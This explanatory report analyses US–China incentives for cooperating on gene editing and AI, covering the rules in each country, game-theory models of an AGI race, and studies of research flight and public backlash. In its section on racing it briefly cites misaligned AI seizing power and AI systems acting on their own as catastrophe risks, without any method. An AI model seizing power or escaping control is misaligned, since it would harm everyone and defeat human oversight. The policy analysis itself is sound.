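# US–China cooperation on gene editing and AI: incentives, obstacles and proposed mechanisms

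## What are gene editing and machine learning, and how do the two countries govern them?

Gene editing means changing DNA at chosen places in a living cell. Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a system learns patterns from data instead of following hand-written rules. The United States and China lead in both. Both technologies are dual use, meaning that they serve medicine, farming and industry but can also cause harm, whether by accident or on purpose. Know-how, products and scandals cross borders more easily than laws do, so what one country permits can hurt the other. This is why there is interest in coordination, in which two governments adjust their rules or actions to each other, with or without a formal agreement.

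### How the technologies work and where they meet

Scientists usually edit genes with CRISPR. A short strand of guide RNA finds the matching stretch of DNA, an enzyme called Cas9 cuts it there, and the cell repairs the cut, which can let scientists disable or alter a gene. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Advanced Gene Editing*, CRISPR is potentially a large improvement over earlier tools in ease of use, speed and efficacy. CRISPR can still cut DNA in the wrong place, and these "off-target" changes are one of the main safety concerns.

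Most of the political argument is about which cells scientists edit. Somatic editing changes ordinary body cells, and the patient's children do not inherit the change. Germline editing changes eggs, sperm or embryos, so the change passes to descendants. Both countries have allowed clinical trials of somatic editing for conditions such as cancer and sickle cell disease, according to The Regulatory Review's *Editing the Human Genome* (2024). Neither country allows a pregnancy from an edited embryo.

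In machine learning, a developer feeds a system many examples, and a training procedure adjusts the system's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit the examples. The language models behind chatbots are trained this way on text. Because nobody writes the resulting rules by hand, even the developers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer. Progress depends heavily on data and on computing power, which comes from specialized chips.

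Biology suits this method because it has a great deal of data about processes too complicated to write out as rules. *What Is Biotechnology, and How Will It Shape America's Future?*, a paper from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, an advisory body that Congress created, uses protein folding as an example. A protein's shape largely determines what it does, and a single protein could in principle take some 10^300 shapes, far too many to check one by one. AlphaFold, a model from Google DeepMind, predicts most structures to within the width of an atom. It can do so because laboratories had spent decades filling a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, with structures they had mostly worked out one at a time.

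Machine learning can improve the design of gene edits. *Machine Learning and gene editing at the helm of a societal evolution* (Zakaria, Marler and colleagues, 2023), a study for the research organization RAND Europe, describes models that predict where CRISPR should cut so that the edit works more often and causes fewer unintended changes. Other models estimate how a genetic variant affects the body. All the experts interviewed for the study agreed that machine learning was speeding up biology, but the combination of the two fields was still at an early stage in 2023. The study scored 66 technologies on a nine-point readiness scale, and the average was 4.4, roughly the stage at which a technology works in a laboratory.

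Both fields need large datasets, and the two countries' data was already partly separate. The main public archives of DNA sequences in the United States, Europe and Japan exchange their data daily, but Zakaria and colleagues list the China National GeneBank as outside that arrangement. The US and Chinese governments now also restrict the movement of genetic data.

### Who is ahead

In late 2026, American companies have the most capable general AI models, known as frontier models. Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, but these trail the American leaders by some months. China's rise was quick. According to Zakaria and colleagues, it published more AI papers than any other country by 2019 and had the largest capital market for AI start-ups by 2020. Neither measure covers chips, for which Chinese developers have relied on American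 designs that US export controls now restrict.

It is harder to say which country leads in gene editing. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology counts more biotechnology patents, companies and Nobel laureates in the United States than in any other country, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved its first CRISPR-based therapy, for sickle cell disease, in 2023. The commission also warns of decline, citing a fall in federal research spending from nearly 2% of national output in the 1960s to 0.6%. That figure covers research in all fields, and the commission has a reason to stress the decline because it advocates American superiority.

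According to Li (2026), in *The Criminal Law Regulatory Logic and Future Pathways of Gene Editing Technology*, China began the first human CRISPR trial in 2016 and has since tested therapies for leukemia, inherited blood disorders and muscular dystrophy. Its clearest advantage is speed. Chinese hospitals can run "investigator-initiated" trials, which doctors start themselves. According to Cross (2026), in *Three deaths in China shake trust in the country's speedy clinical trial system*, the national drug regulator does not oversee these trials, and many American biotech leaders envy them. Some of China's lead therefore comes from a difference in rules and could shrink if the rules changed.

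### The rules on AI

Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI. The White House sets most federal policy, which can change with each president. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department, tests models by agreement with the companies. This testing is formally voluntary, although the department's export controls give it a stronger way to put pressure on them. The states have gone further. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state.

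China also has no single AI law, but it has more binding national rules than the United States, and they apply mainly to products offered to the public. The lead agency is the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, which issued interim measures on generative AI with six other bodies in 2023. The measures make providers responsible for what their systems produce, and they require any service that could sway public opinion to undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm. They do not cover research that a company keeps in-house. Since September 2025, providers must also label AI-generated content. More extreme dangers, including help with biological weapons, are covered in the non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework, which a Chinese standards committee published in 2024 and revised in 2025.

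### The rules on gene editing

In the United States, the FDA decides whether a human trial may begin and whether a therapy may be sold. These decisions are binding, but developers don't have to follow the agency's technical advice. For example, in April 2026 it issued draft guidance on using DNA sequencing to check the safety of gene-editing therapies (Kartal Allen, 2026, *FDA shares guide on genome editing best practices*). Developers may use another method if it satisfies the law (PolicyRisk, *FDA Guides Gene Therapy Safety with Super-Smart DNA Sequencing Tech*).

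Congress blocks germline editing through a rider, a condition on the FDA's budget. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Why human germline editing might never be legal in the US* explains that the FDA would regulate such editing as a gene therapy, but federal law keeps the agency from reviewing any application. The Genetic Literacy Project's timeline shows that Congress has passed the rider every year since 2015. The House version for fiscal year 2027 forbids the FDA to spend money even on receiving an application and adds that none may take effect, according to FDA Law Blog's *Riders on the Storm Part 1*. A trial needs an application in effect, so the rider works as a ban, but it lapses unless Congress renews it. The National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of medical research, also refuses to fund the editing of human embryos, though private money can still pay for laboratory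 work.

China's rules were initially the weaker of the two countries', but its law is now the harsher. In 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies. The Library of Congress (2018) found at the time that the applicable rules capped a hospital's fine at 30,000 yuan, about $4,300, and that the criminal code contained no specific offense. Since March 2021 the code has outlawed implanting an edited human embryo in a human or animal body, according to the text quoted in Sixth Tone's *Can China’s New Criminal Law Deter the Next He Jiankui?*. The ban's legal force comes from the criminal code, but ethical guidelines issued in 2024 also call any clinical research on germline editing "irresponsible and not allowed", according to Xinhua's *China publishes ethical guidelines for human genome editing research* (2024). Zhang (2024), in *China’s ethics guidelines*,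 counts the guidelines as at least the fourth national statement of the ban and notes that the committee behind them had lost its administrative function the year before.

China's main rules for somatic trials are now in the State Council's *Regulation on the Administration of Clinical Research on and Clinical Translational Application* (2025), or Order 818, which covers new biomedical techniques and took effect on May 1, 2026. It puts the national health ministry in charge. Only top-grade hospitals may run trials, and only after laboratory and animal work has shown that the technique is safe and effective and the hospital's academic and ethics committees have approved. The hospital then has five working days to file the trial with the ministry, which can suspend it and must end it if an evaluation finds major risks. The ministry must also approve a technique before hospitals use it routinely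 on patients. A hospital that carries out forbidden research faces a fine of at least one million yuan, more than thirty times the old maximum, and the people responsible can be banned from such research for life.

Morgan Lewis' *China's Order 818* (2026) explains that the older route through the drug regulator remains open alongside the new one. BioCentury expects the new route to keep trials fast (*New rules add rigor while fueling China’s gene and cell therapy engine*, 2026). An old weakness remains, because the institution that wants to run a trial is still the first to review it. Qiu (2026), in *What China’s Gene-Editing Deaths Reveal About Its Biotech Industry*, describes a Shanghai hospital that approved an experimental treatment for a young girl before toxicology findings showed liver and kidney damage in monkeys. She died within days of the injection in March 2025, and the researchers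 did not disclose her death. Order 818 adds a check by outside evaluators, but only after the hospital has approved the trial.

### Why the two sets of rules grew up differently

Zakaria and colleagues compared landmark policies in the United States, Britain, China and the European Union over several decades. They found that gene-editing policy developed cautiously, while AI policy focused on investment and growth. The contrast is sharpest in how governments reacted to surprises. The births of gene-edited babies in 2018 led to bans and calls for global oversight. After China published its national AI plan in 2017, the European Union, the United States and Britain each responded with its own plan, and in 2022 the US government put large subsidies into chip manufacturing. The study's explanation is that gene editing intervenes directly in living things, whereas AI had few obvious uses that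 put people at risk until large language models arrived.

The broad pattern is convincing, despite some problems. The study was a small pilot of selected well-known policies, and its coverage of AI stops in mid-2023, just before governments turned to regulating it. American farm policy does not fit the pattern, since the US government has treated genetically modified crops much like any others. The study also lists China as having no special rules on gene editing in human health, although China's criminal code had begun to punish the implanting of edited embryos two years earlier.

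The study found almost no policy in 2023 that covered gene editing and machine learning together. Its one developed example was AI in medical devices, where regulators had tended to approve only algorithms that stay fixed once in use. Governments have since added some policies, mostly to prevent misuse. In 2024 the White House published a framework for synthesis screening, the checks that makers of custom DNA run on their orders and customers, and in May 2025 it ordered a revision. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for testing frontier models for biological risk. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology lists language from the House of Representatives that would have the Department of Agriculture work with two other agencies on a framework for regulating biotechnology products as platforms.

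Medical rules, by contrast, apply whether or not an AI model helped design the treatment. Order 818 covers techniques that act on human cells and molecules, and the FDA's draft guidance concerns the safety of the edited product. This is a sensible way to protect patients, but neither document covers the design models. Their use is no longer confined to the laboratory. In October 2026 the Center for Genetics and Society carried a New York Times report that scientists had treated a human patient with AI-designed viruses for the first time.

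### Four things called cooperation

Cooperation between the two countries on these technologies can mean common rules, warnings about incidents, joint research or limits on development. These require quite different levels of trust, so people who favor one may oppose another.

Common rules require the least of the two governments. Each can adopt a rule for its own reasons and read the other's in public, though a published rule doesn't show whether anyone enforces it. The two countries already have a common rule in substance, since both block pregnancies from edited embryos, China through criminal law and the United States through a budget rider. No treaty connects the two measures. An international broker can help by drafting guidance where governments have none. The International Society for Stem Cell Research published guidelines in 2016 that, according to Zakaria and colleagues, soon became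 the standard for scientists in both countries.

A warning about an incident is easy to send but can harm the sender, who admits a failure and has to trust that the other side will not exploit it. The receiver also has to believe the message. In the Shanghai case, investigative reporting, rather than the hospital, revealed the girl's death. Qiu writes that this and other hidden deaths prompted warnings against using Chinese trial data in American drug development. Officials who expect that reaction have a reason not to disclose incidents.

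Joint research requires trust because partners hand over samples, data and skills that they cannot take back, and with dual-use work neither can be sure how the other will later use them. China manages this risk by requiring health ministry approval for any international project that uses its human genetic resources, under the rules described in Xinhua's *China issues revised rules on management of human genetic resources* (2026).

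Limits on development require the most from governments. A government that holds back a line of research, or the training of a more powerful model, gives up a possible advantage while its rival may be continuing in secret. It needs either confidence in the rival's restraint or verification, a way to check that the rival is keeping the agreement. It also has to judge whether restraint would be worthwhile even if the rival did hold back.

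## When would each country gain by holding back?

A government deciding whether to hold back has to compare what it would lose by going slower with what both countries would lose in a hurried race, and guess what its rival will do. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps to analyze this decision. Most of the formal work concerns a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Gene editing has different payoffs, so some of the conclusions don't apply to it.

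### Two games

Suppose two countries each choose whether to race or hold back, without knowing the other's choice. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for each country, with Country 1's result first.

| | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **Country 1 races** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither defected. If Country 2 holds back, Country 1 gets 5 by racing and only 4 by holding back. If Country 2 races, Country 1 gets 2 by racing and nothing by holding back. Country 2 has the same incentives, so both race and get 2 each instead of the 4 they would each get by both holding back. A promise alone doesn't help, because each country gains by breaking it even if the other keeps its word.

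The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* uses nuclear weapons as an example. A country loses 1 point by building them but can take 2 points from its rival if it builds them first. Each country therefore builds them, and both end up 1 point worse off than if neither had. Using the weapons is a different game, because the other side can retaliate and destroy the attacker. Decisions about the same technology can have quite different payoffs, so it matters which decision a model describes.

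Now suppose that any race costs both countries an expected loss, L, through accidents, misuse or war, even if only one of them races. With L = 2, the table becomes:

| | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 holds back** | 4, 4 | −2, 3 |
| **Country 1 races** | 3, −2 | 0, 0 |

This is a stag hunt, in which both countries do best if both hold back, but each has to trust the other to do so. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together, while any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. Country 1 now does better by holding back if Country 2 does too, but it should still race if Country 2 races, because the loss will come anyway. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, so the countries could end up in either.

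### How much trust does restraint need?

Let p be the chance, in Country 1's judgment, that Country 2 holds back. Holding back then gives Country 1 an expected 4p − L(1 − p), and racing gives it (5 − L)p + (2 − L)(1 − p). Holding back is at least as good when

p ≥ 2 / (1 + L)

With L = 2, p must reach two thirds, but with L = 3, one half is enough. Belief in shared danger and well-founded trust in the other side can therefore partly replace each other. For example, a government that is more worried about racing needs less trust in its rival.

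Neither a large L nor the rival's restraint is enough on its own to make holding back worthwhile. If L is below 1, Country 1 does better by racing even when the rival is certain to hold back. If the rival is certain to race, Country 1 should race too, however large L is. This second result depends on the assumption that a single racer causes the whole loss. If a second racer added more than 2 to the loss, Country 1 would still do better to hold back.

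Each country's choice also depends on what it thinks the other believes. Suppose Country 1 puts L at 3 but thinks that Country 2 puts it at 0.5. Country 1 will expect Country 2 to race, and so will race itself. Worry does little to prevent a race unless both countries are worried and each knows that the other is.

### Three analyses of the AI race

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the American research organization RAND, models the same choice in more general terms. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk. In the model, exactly one country builds AGI and gets a benefit A, while the other gets a smaller benefit B from adopting the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates,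 the slower country's chance falls to x, which is less than a half. If either country accelerates, both incur a loss c.

Accelerating is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B) to a country, the extra chance of being first multiplied by the value of being first. If this is greater than the shared cost c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they are in what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, which here has the structure of a stag hunt. For example, with the invented values A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, accelerating is worth 2. The countries are then in a prisoner's dilemma if c is 1 and a stag hunt if c is 3. In the stag hunt, the payoffs imply that p must be at least 2/3, the value of accelerating divided by the cost.

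The study's title therefore refers to only one of its two possible results. Abraham and colleagues don't estimate A, B, x or c. They present the model as a neutral way for policymakers to discuss their own beliefs about those values.

They also consider a race that lasts for many rounds. In each round, either AGI arrives and the game ends, or both countries collect ordinary returns from the AI they already have. These returns matter more when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the value of accelerating exceeds the shared cost by 5, and that each country sticks to one strategy throughout. If AGI has a 1% chance of arriving in each round, restraint is stable as long as it brings a country about 0.05 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50%, restraint has to bring 5 more per round.

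Restraint is easier to sustain if the countries can respond to each other. Each can hold back until the other accelerates, and then accelerate permanently. When AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, this threat can sustain cooperation, provided that mutual caution brings better ordinary returns than mutual haste. The threat fails if a country can't tell that its rival has accelerated, which is why Abraham and colleagues consider verification so important. In a prisoner's dilemma, it also fails if both countries know which round will be the last. Neither can be punished after that round, so both defect in it. That removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first.

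*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), another RAND paper, is more pessimistic. It begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which the US and Chinese economies would grow fastest if the two countries cooperated, but their incentives lead them to sabotage each other. The paper then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated play, and the option of striking first, each of which makes the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when the model includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse, the spread of the technology, and misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend). Even then, the two countries would cooperate on nonproliferation, a narrower aim than slowing down.

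Playing repeated rounds can help the countries in the model by Abraham and colleagues but hurts them in Root's, probably because the two models allow different kinds of moves. A country that has only fallen behind can respond in the next round, but one that has been sabotaged may be less able to.

Some strategists think the threat of sabotage could produce restraint. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a system modeled on nuclear deterrence, in which rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive attempt to dominate through AI. One weakness of this approach is that a country could protect its AI projects so well against cyberattacks and covert sabotage that its rivals could carry out the threat only with missiles. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, offers mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats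 of preventive war.

That objection comes from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, two philosophers who argue that racing is against the interest of any country, including the likely winner. They start with the payoffs that an advocate of racing might assume, and change them in three steps:

| Step in the argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
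|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| A race is more dangerous than its advocates think | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| A lead is worth less than they think | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation has benefits of its own | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Only the order of the numbers is meant to matter. The top row is a prisoner's dilemma and the bottom row is a stag hunt.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways AI could cause a catastrophe: misaligned AI could seize power, people could misuse AI that works as intended, a rival could start a preventive war, repeated disruptions could cause society to break down, or people could gradually hand control to machines. Making AI do what its developers intend would remove only the first danger. A race would leave less time for that work. If development ran twice as fast, researchers would have half as long to study each generation of AI before the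 next replaced it.

A lead is less valuable if dominance requires being far ahead. A country that is only slightly ahead may be unable to overpower its rival, and the rival can catch up by stealing models or slow the leader by sabotage. Holding back also becomes more attractive if cooperation, backed by verification and penalties, brings benefits such as joint safety standards and research.

The argument depends on its last step more than it may seem to. In the third row, racing alone and mutual restraint are tied at 3, and racing is still better if the other side races, so the slightest doubt about the rival would favor racing. The game becomes a stag hunt only when Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add the benefits of successful cooperation. A reader who doubts that the United States and China could run such an agreement might therefore accept every warning about AI and still want to race.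 If a lone racer also endangers everyone, as Abraham and colleagues assume, subtracting 2 from every outcome in the top row that involves racing turns that row directly into a stag hunt.

The three analyses therefore differ mainly in how large they take the shared danger to be compared with the advantage of racing alone. Abraham and colleagues leave the comparison open, Root adds the cumulative dangers only at the end, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the danger is large and the advantage doubtful. Nobody has measured either quantity, so the choice between racing and holding back depends largely on beliefs about them. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises on how the US government might respond to AGI, in which participants who thought that AGI gave a first-mover advantage favored a more aggressive response.

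### How large is the shared danger?

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns of losing the race, starting a war and losing control of AI. Losing the race is a private loss, and a country may see that risk as a reason to go faster. War and loss of control belong in L because they would hurt both sides.

Rendall and colleagues' argument about war rests partly on uncertainty. A government can count its rival's missiles and aircraft, but it can't count AI capability the same way, so each country might enter a crisis believing it would win. A country might also be tempted to act first if it feared that its rival's AI would soon be able to find its nuclear submarines and mobile launchers. The political scientist James Fearon is less worried, because countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against very advanced AI. Rendall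 and colleagues reply that mistaken fears could still make leaders quick to attack.

Going slowly may also have dangers. Sarah Kreps argues in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that getting to AGI faster could make relations more stable, because the main danger is the long, ambiguous period before it arrives. If Kreps is right, a slower pace would prolong the time in which each country has to guess how close the other is. This drawback depends on the countries remaining unable to check on each other, and moving faster would do nothing to reduce the danger of losing control of AI.

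### Different dangers, different incentives

A single number for the shared loss leaves out a lot of detail. *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation*, an August 2025 RAND paper by Michael Chase and William Marcellino, separately considers five security problems that AGI could create. Jim Mitre and Joel Predd had set out these problems in February 2025: wonder weapons, broad shifts in national power, non-experts who become able to make weapons of mass destruction, AI systems that act on their own, and instability between states.

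Chase and Marcellino conclude that AGI could increase the risk of conflict but could also give the two governments reasons to reduce risk together. They expect at least some cooperation to help both countries avoid bad outcomes. According to a RAND summary, they do not expect cooperation to arise by itself and think it will take "a deliberate and carefully calibrated diplomatic effort" that should begin immediately.

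Cooperation probably has the best chance against threats to both countries, such as a terrorist with a biological weapon or an AI system that nobody controls. A new weapon or a shift in power helps one country at the other's expense, so each has a strong incentive to compete to be first. Instability falls in between, since neither wants an accidental war but each may gain by seeming willing to risk one. The two governments could therefore be in two games at once, a prisoner's dilemma over military AI and a stag hunt over keeping dangerous capabilities from terrorists. They wouldn't need to settle the military contest before cooperating on terrorism, although an AI model that is useful to a military is often useful to terrorists too.

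The incentives may also change as the technology develops. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, considers four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is close to it, only one has it, or both have it. It expects rivalry and the need for coordination to remain in tension throughout, and advises policymakers to manage that tension rather than choose unrestrained competition or unrealistic cooperation. The repeated game gives both countries a reason to start cooperating early. While AGI seems distant, each has many rounds of ordinary returns to lose if cooperation breaks down. Once one country is close, the threat of future punishment deters much less.

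### Companies and short-lived leads

Abraham and colleagues assume that governments guide the choices of their companies. But a company's payoffs may differ considerably from its government's, because the company keeps much of the profit from a lead and bears only part of the harm. In the invented example, a country that puts L at 3 would hold back if it thought its rival was at least 50% likely to do the same. A company that expected to bear a fifth of that loss would put L at 0.6 and would race no matter how much it trusted its competitors. An agreement between governments would therefore fail unless each could bind its own companies.

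Companies also influence what governments believe. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes a "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that the belief survives because companies prefer to avoid oversight and politicians prefer simple stories. A company's interest in a claim doesn't make it false, but it is a reason to look for evidence from other sources.

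Abiri's main evidence is that leads in AI fade quickly. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. If the second country soon gets most of what the first one has, then A − B is small and each country has less reason to race. Coming second may even be an advantage, since a follower can learn from the leader's mistakes and spending.

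Even a small gap in test scores could matter, because if AI began to speed up its own development, a lead of a few months might widen before the rival could catch up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such rapid progress would also be the hardest to control, so the leading country might not keep the advantage for itself. Their reply seems sound, but it would persuade only a government that already took the risk of losing control seriously.

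US export controls on advanced chips are meant to slow China's progress. If they work, a lead lasts longer, which increases the reward for racing. A government that expects to win may accept this, but it makes a stag hunt, in which each country does best if both hold back, less likely.

The model also gives the two countries identical payoffs and perceptions, though in reality these may differ. Abraham and colleagues note evidence that the United States is more focused on building frontier models, while China may be more focused on spreading AI through its economy. Countries with different goals have less reason to race each other, but they may also find it harder to agree on what each should give up.

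### Is there a race?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count a country as racing only if the goal of reaching AGI before others is the main driver of its actions on frontier AI. They concluded in 2025 that no such race was under way, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and many frontier models were open-weight. They also cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found no support in China's public statements or investment for the view that it was racing to AGI. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues wrote that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans.

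On this view, the idea of an AI race is mainly American. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, and President Trump has said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Paul Triolo writes in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that a winner-takes-all view has taken hold in Washington, including at most of its think tanks. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said on The New York Times' *China's Not the Problem. We Are* that he found it hard to call the competition a race because the two countries have such different goals for AI.

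Critics worry that describing the competition as a race could turn it into one. In a stag hunt, an American declaration that the race is on makes Beijing think Washington is less likely to hold back. Beijing then has a reason to race, and Washington can point to China's response as proof that it was right. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the same reasoning to answer the objection that a country must race if its rival does. They argue that no rival is certain to race, and that a country's own restraint makes its rival less likely to do so.

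There are good replies to this argument. Abiri finds that officials and companies in both China and the United States use the race to argue against regulation, so the story isn't purely American. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* questions key parts of Washington's account but accepts that the competition is real. RAND (2026) describes five related races, including those to develop AGI, gain military power from AI and adopt AI throughout the economy. China could be competing hard in the others without sprinting toward AGI. A cautious American official might add that China's goals could change, perhaps in secret, and that the United States would then have lost time by holding back.

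The evidence for broad competition is strong, but the evidence that China is racing to build AGI is much weaker. How a government should respond depends on which game it is in. In a stag hunt, each country does best by holding back if the other does, so signs that China is holding back give the United States a strong reason to do the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, those signs only mean that racing would bring a payoff of 5 instead of 2. Two people who agree about China's intentions can therefore disagree about what to do if only one of them believes that a race would endanger the winner too.

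### Why gene editing is different

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a race needs a clear finish, and that nobody speaks of a race in national output. Gene editing has no finish line either, because its gains come one therapy or crop at a time. The first company to treat a disease may earn patents and sales, but a company elsewhere can still treat another disease, and patients in both countries can benefit from either success. In the AI model's terms, A − B is usually small.

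The closest fit is a repeated game with no end. Cooperation then depends on the ordinary returns, especially whether the countries gain more over the years when both are cautious than when both rush. Rushing has attractions, such as the early results in patients that Chinese researchers get from investigator-initiated trials. But the direct harm from a careless trial falls mostly on patients at home, so each country has its own reasons to be careful. Much of gene therapy may pose no dilemma between the two governments, because each can protect its own patients without waiting for the other.

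Germline editing seems to be an even easier case. A country gains little by being first to produce edited children, so it can prefer restraint whatever its rival does. This would help explain why the United States and China both came to block such pregnancies without a treaty. The incentives would change if embryo editing offered benefits that families would travel and pay for, because the stricter country would then lose business to the other.

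The comparison with AI is closest for research that could make a disease more dangerous, because an outbreak could harm both countries wherever it began. Abraham and colleagues cite the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans biological weapons, as a case in which rivals accepted restraint because they recognized a shared danger. The treaty is an imperfect precedent for their model because it has no inspection system, while the cooperation they describe depends on each country being able to tell whether the other is cheating.

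## How does a scandal or a lax rule in one country affect the other?

A careless gene-editing trial mostly harms patients where it takes place, but it can also damage the field in other countries. *Innovation and Interdependence* (O'Brien-Udry and Pratt, 2024) describes two ways in which one country's choices affect another. The first is regulatory arbitrage, in which researchers and companies move their work to the country with weaker rules. The second is public backlash, in which news of a misuse turns people against the technology even in countries whose own scientists did nothing wrong.

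Governments have a reason to regulate too little, because a country that loosens its rules keeps the new laboratories, trials and patents but shares the damage from a scandal with every other country in the field. Each country may prefer loose rules for itself and strict rules for everyone else. This is a prisoner's dilemma even in medicine, where there is no race to finish first.

### Moving to the weaker rules

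According to O'Brien-Udry and Pratt, arbitrage needs three conditions: a breakthrough that makes the work more rewarding, rules that differ between countries, and people who are free to move. CRISPR made gene editing both more rewarding and easier to do in many places. By 2019 it had cut the cost of designing one editing template from $1,000 to $65.

Researchers based in the United States took work on embryo DNA to clinics in Mexico and Ukraine to avoid breaking federal law, and the Ukrainian clinic now treats patients from the United States, Israel and Spain. Governments also come under pressure to loosen their rules before anyone leaves. European plant breeders have told the European Union that its restrictions put them at a disadvantage, and the US government relaxed its rules on gene-edited crops and livestock after farm producers asked it to.

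South Korea tightened its permissive research rules after a scandal and later relaxed them in part. The permissive rules had helped it become a leader in cloning in the late 1990s. In 2004 its most celebrated cloning scientist, Woo Suk Hwang, said that his team would go to Singapore, mainland China or perhaps Britain if the government banned its research. Reports in 2005 revealed that Hwang had fabricated results and coerced women in the laboratory into donating eggs. The government tightened the law, and some Korean scientists continued their embryo research in the United States. Others lobbied at home, and in 2019 South Korea revised the law to allow gene therapy research.

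To find out whether such moves are common, O'Brien-Udry and Pratt collected about 120,000 papers on genetic engineering from 2002 to 2021 and used the employers listed on them to trace where more than 100,000 researchers worked. They then combined three earlier surveys of national policy to score the strictness of gene-editing rules in 39 countries on a scale from −2.1 to 3.3. If arbitrage matters, researchers should have become more likely to move to permissive countries after CRISPR appeared in 2012.

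Gene-editing researchers did move towards countries with laxer rules, but only slightly. For each point by which the destination's rules were stricter than those in the country of origin, about 0.03 fewer researchers a year moved between the two. Added up over all destinations, this implies that Germany, which has strict rules, lost about 31 gene-editing researchers between 2012 and 2019, or roughly four a year. Stricter countries also had fewer gene therapy trials and patent applications after 2012 than their other characteristics would predict, although the evidence on trials was weak. Mental health researchers, whose field is unrelated, showed no similar shift towards countries with permissive gene-editing rules, which makes it less likely that those countries were becoming more attractive to all scientists.

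The size of the effect is uncertain. *Innovation and Interdependence* (O'Brien-Udry and Pratt 2022), an earlier version of the study, used a somewhat different model and sample and put the effect at about 0.2 researchers a year, more than six times the later estimate. The method also tracks people by name, and although it leaves out the most common names, two scientists who share a name could still look like one who moved abroad. This is a particular problem with Chinese names written in the Latin alphabet.

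A more basic limitation is that the United States and China are both among the most permissive countries on the scale. The study can therefore show that scientists move from countries like Germany to countries like the United States and China, but it offers little evidence of arbitrage between those two. Its three policy surveys also date from 2014 to 2020, before China made it a crime to implant an edited embryo.

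### How a foreign scandal changes opinion at home

Backlash can set a field back for years. In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania, died after an unexpected immune reaction. Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR, later said the death made the whole field mostly disappear for at least a decade. O'Brien-Udry and Pratt asked whether Americans would react the same way to a scandal abroad.

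About 1,200 Americans took part in an online survey experiment in July 2020, with quotas to match the census. Everyone read a short explanation of gene editing that used wheat as its example. A control group then went straight to the questions. The others first read an invented news article, dated January 2021, about scientists who had deleted genes linked to breast and prostate cancer from a group of infants. The article described the long-term effects as unclear and mentioned fears of "designer babies". The computer randomly assigned each reader one of three versions, which differed only in whether the scientists were American, British or Chinese.

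Respondents then rated their agreement with four statements on a scale from 0 to 10. The table shows how much each version of the article changed the average rating compared with the control group.

| Statement | US scandal | UK scandal | China scandal |
|---|---|---|---|
| US patients should have access to gene-editing treatments | −0.52 | −0.37 | −0.82 |
| The US government should fund gene-editing research | −0.55 | −0.64 | −0.91 |
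| Most US scientists work safely and responsibly | −0.38 | −0.06 | −0.45 |
| US gene-editing research needs stricter regulation | +0.03 | +0.04 | −0.05 |

A scandal in China reduced support for American research and treatment by nearly a point and made Americans trust their own scientists less. The differences between the effects of the Chinese and American scandals were small enough to be due to chance, although the Chinese scandal seems to have done more damage. All the changes in the bottom row were also small enough to be due to chance. Support for stricter regulation was already high in the control group, which may have left little room for it to rise.

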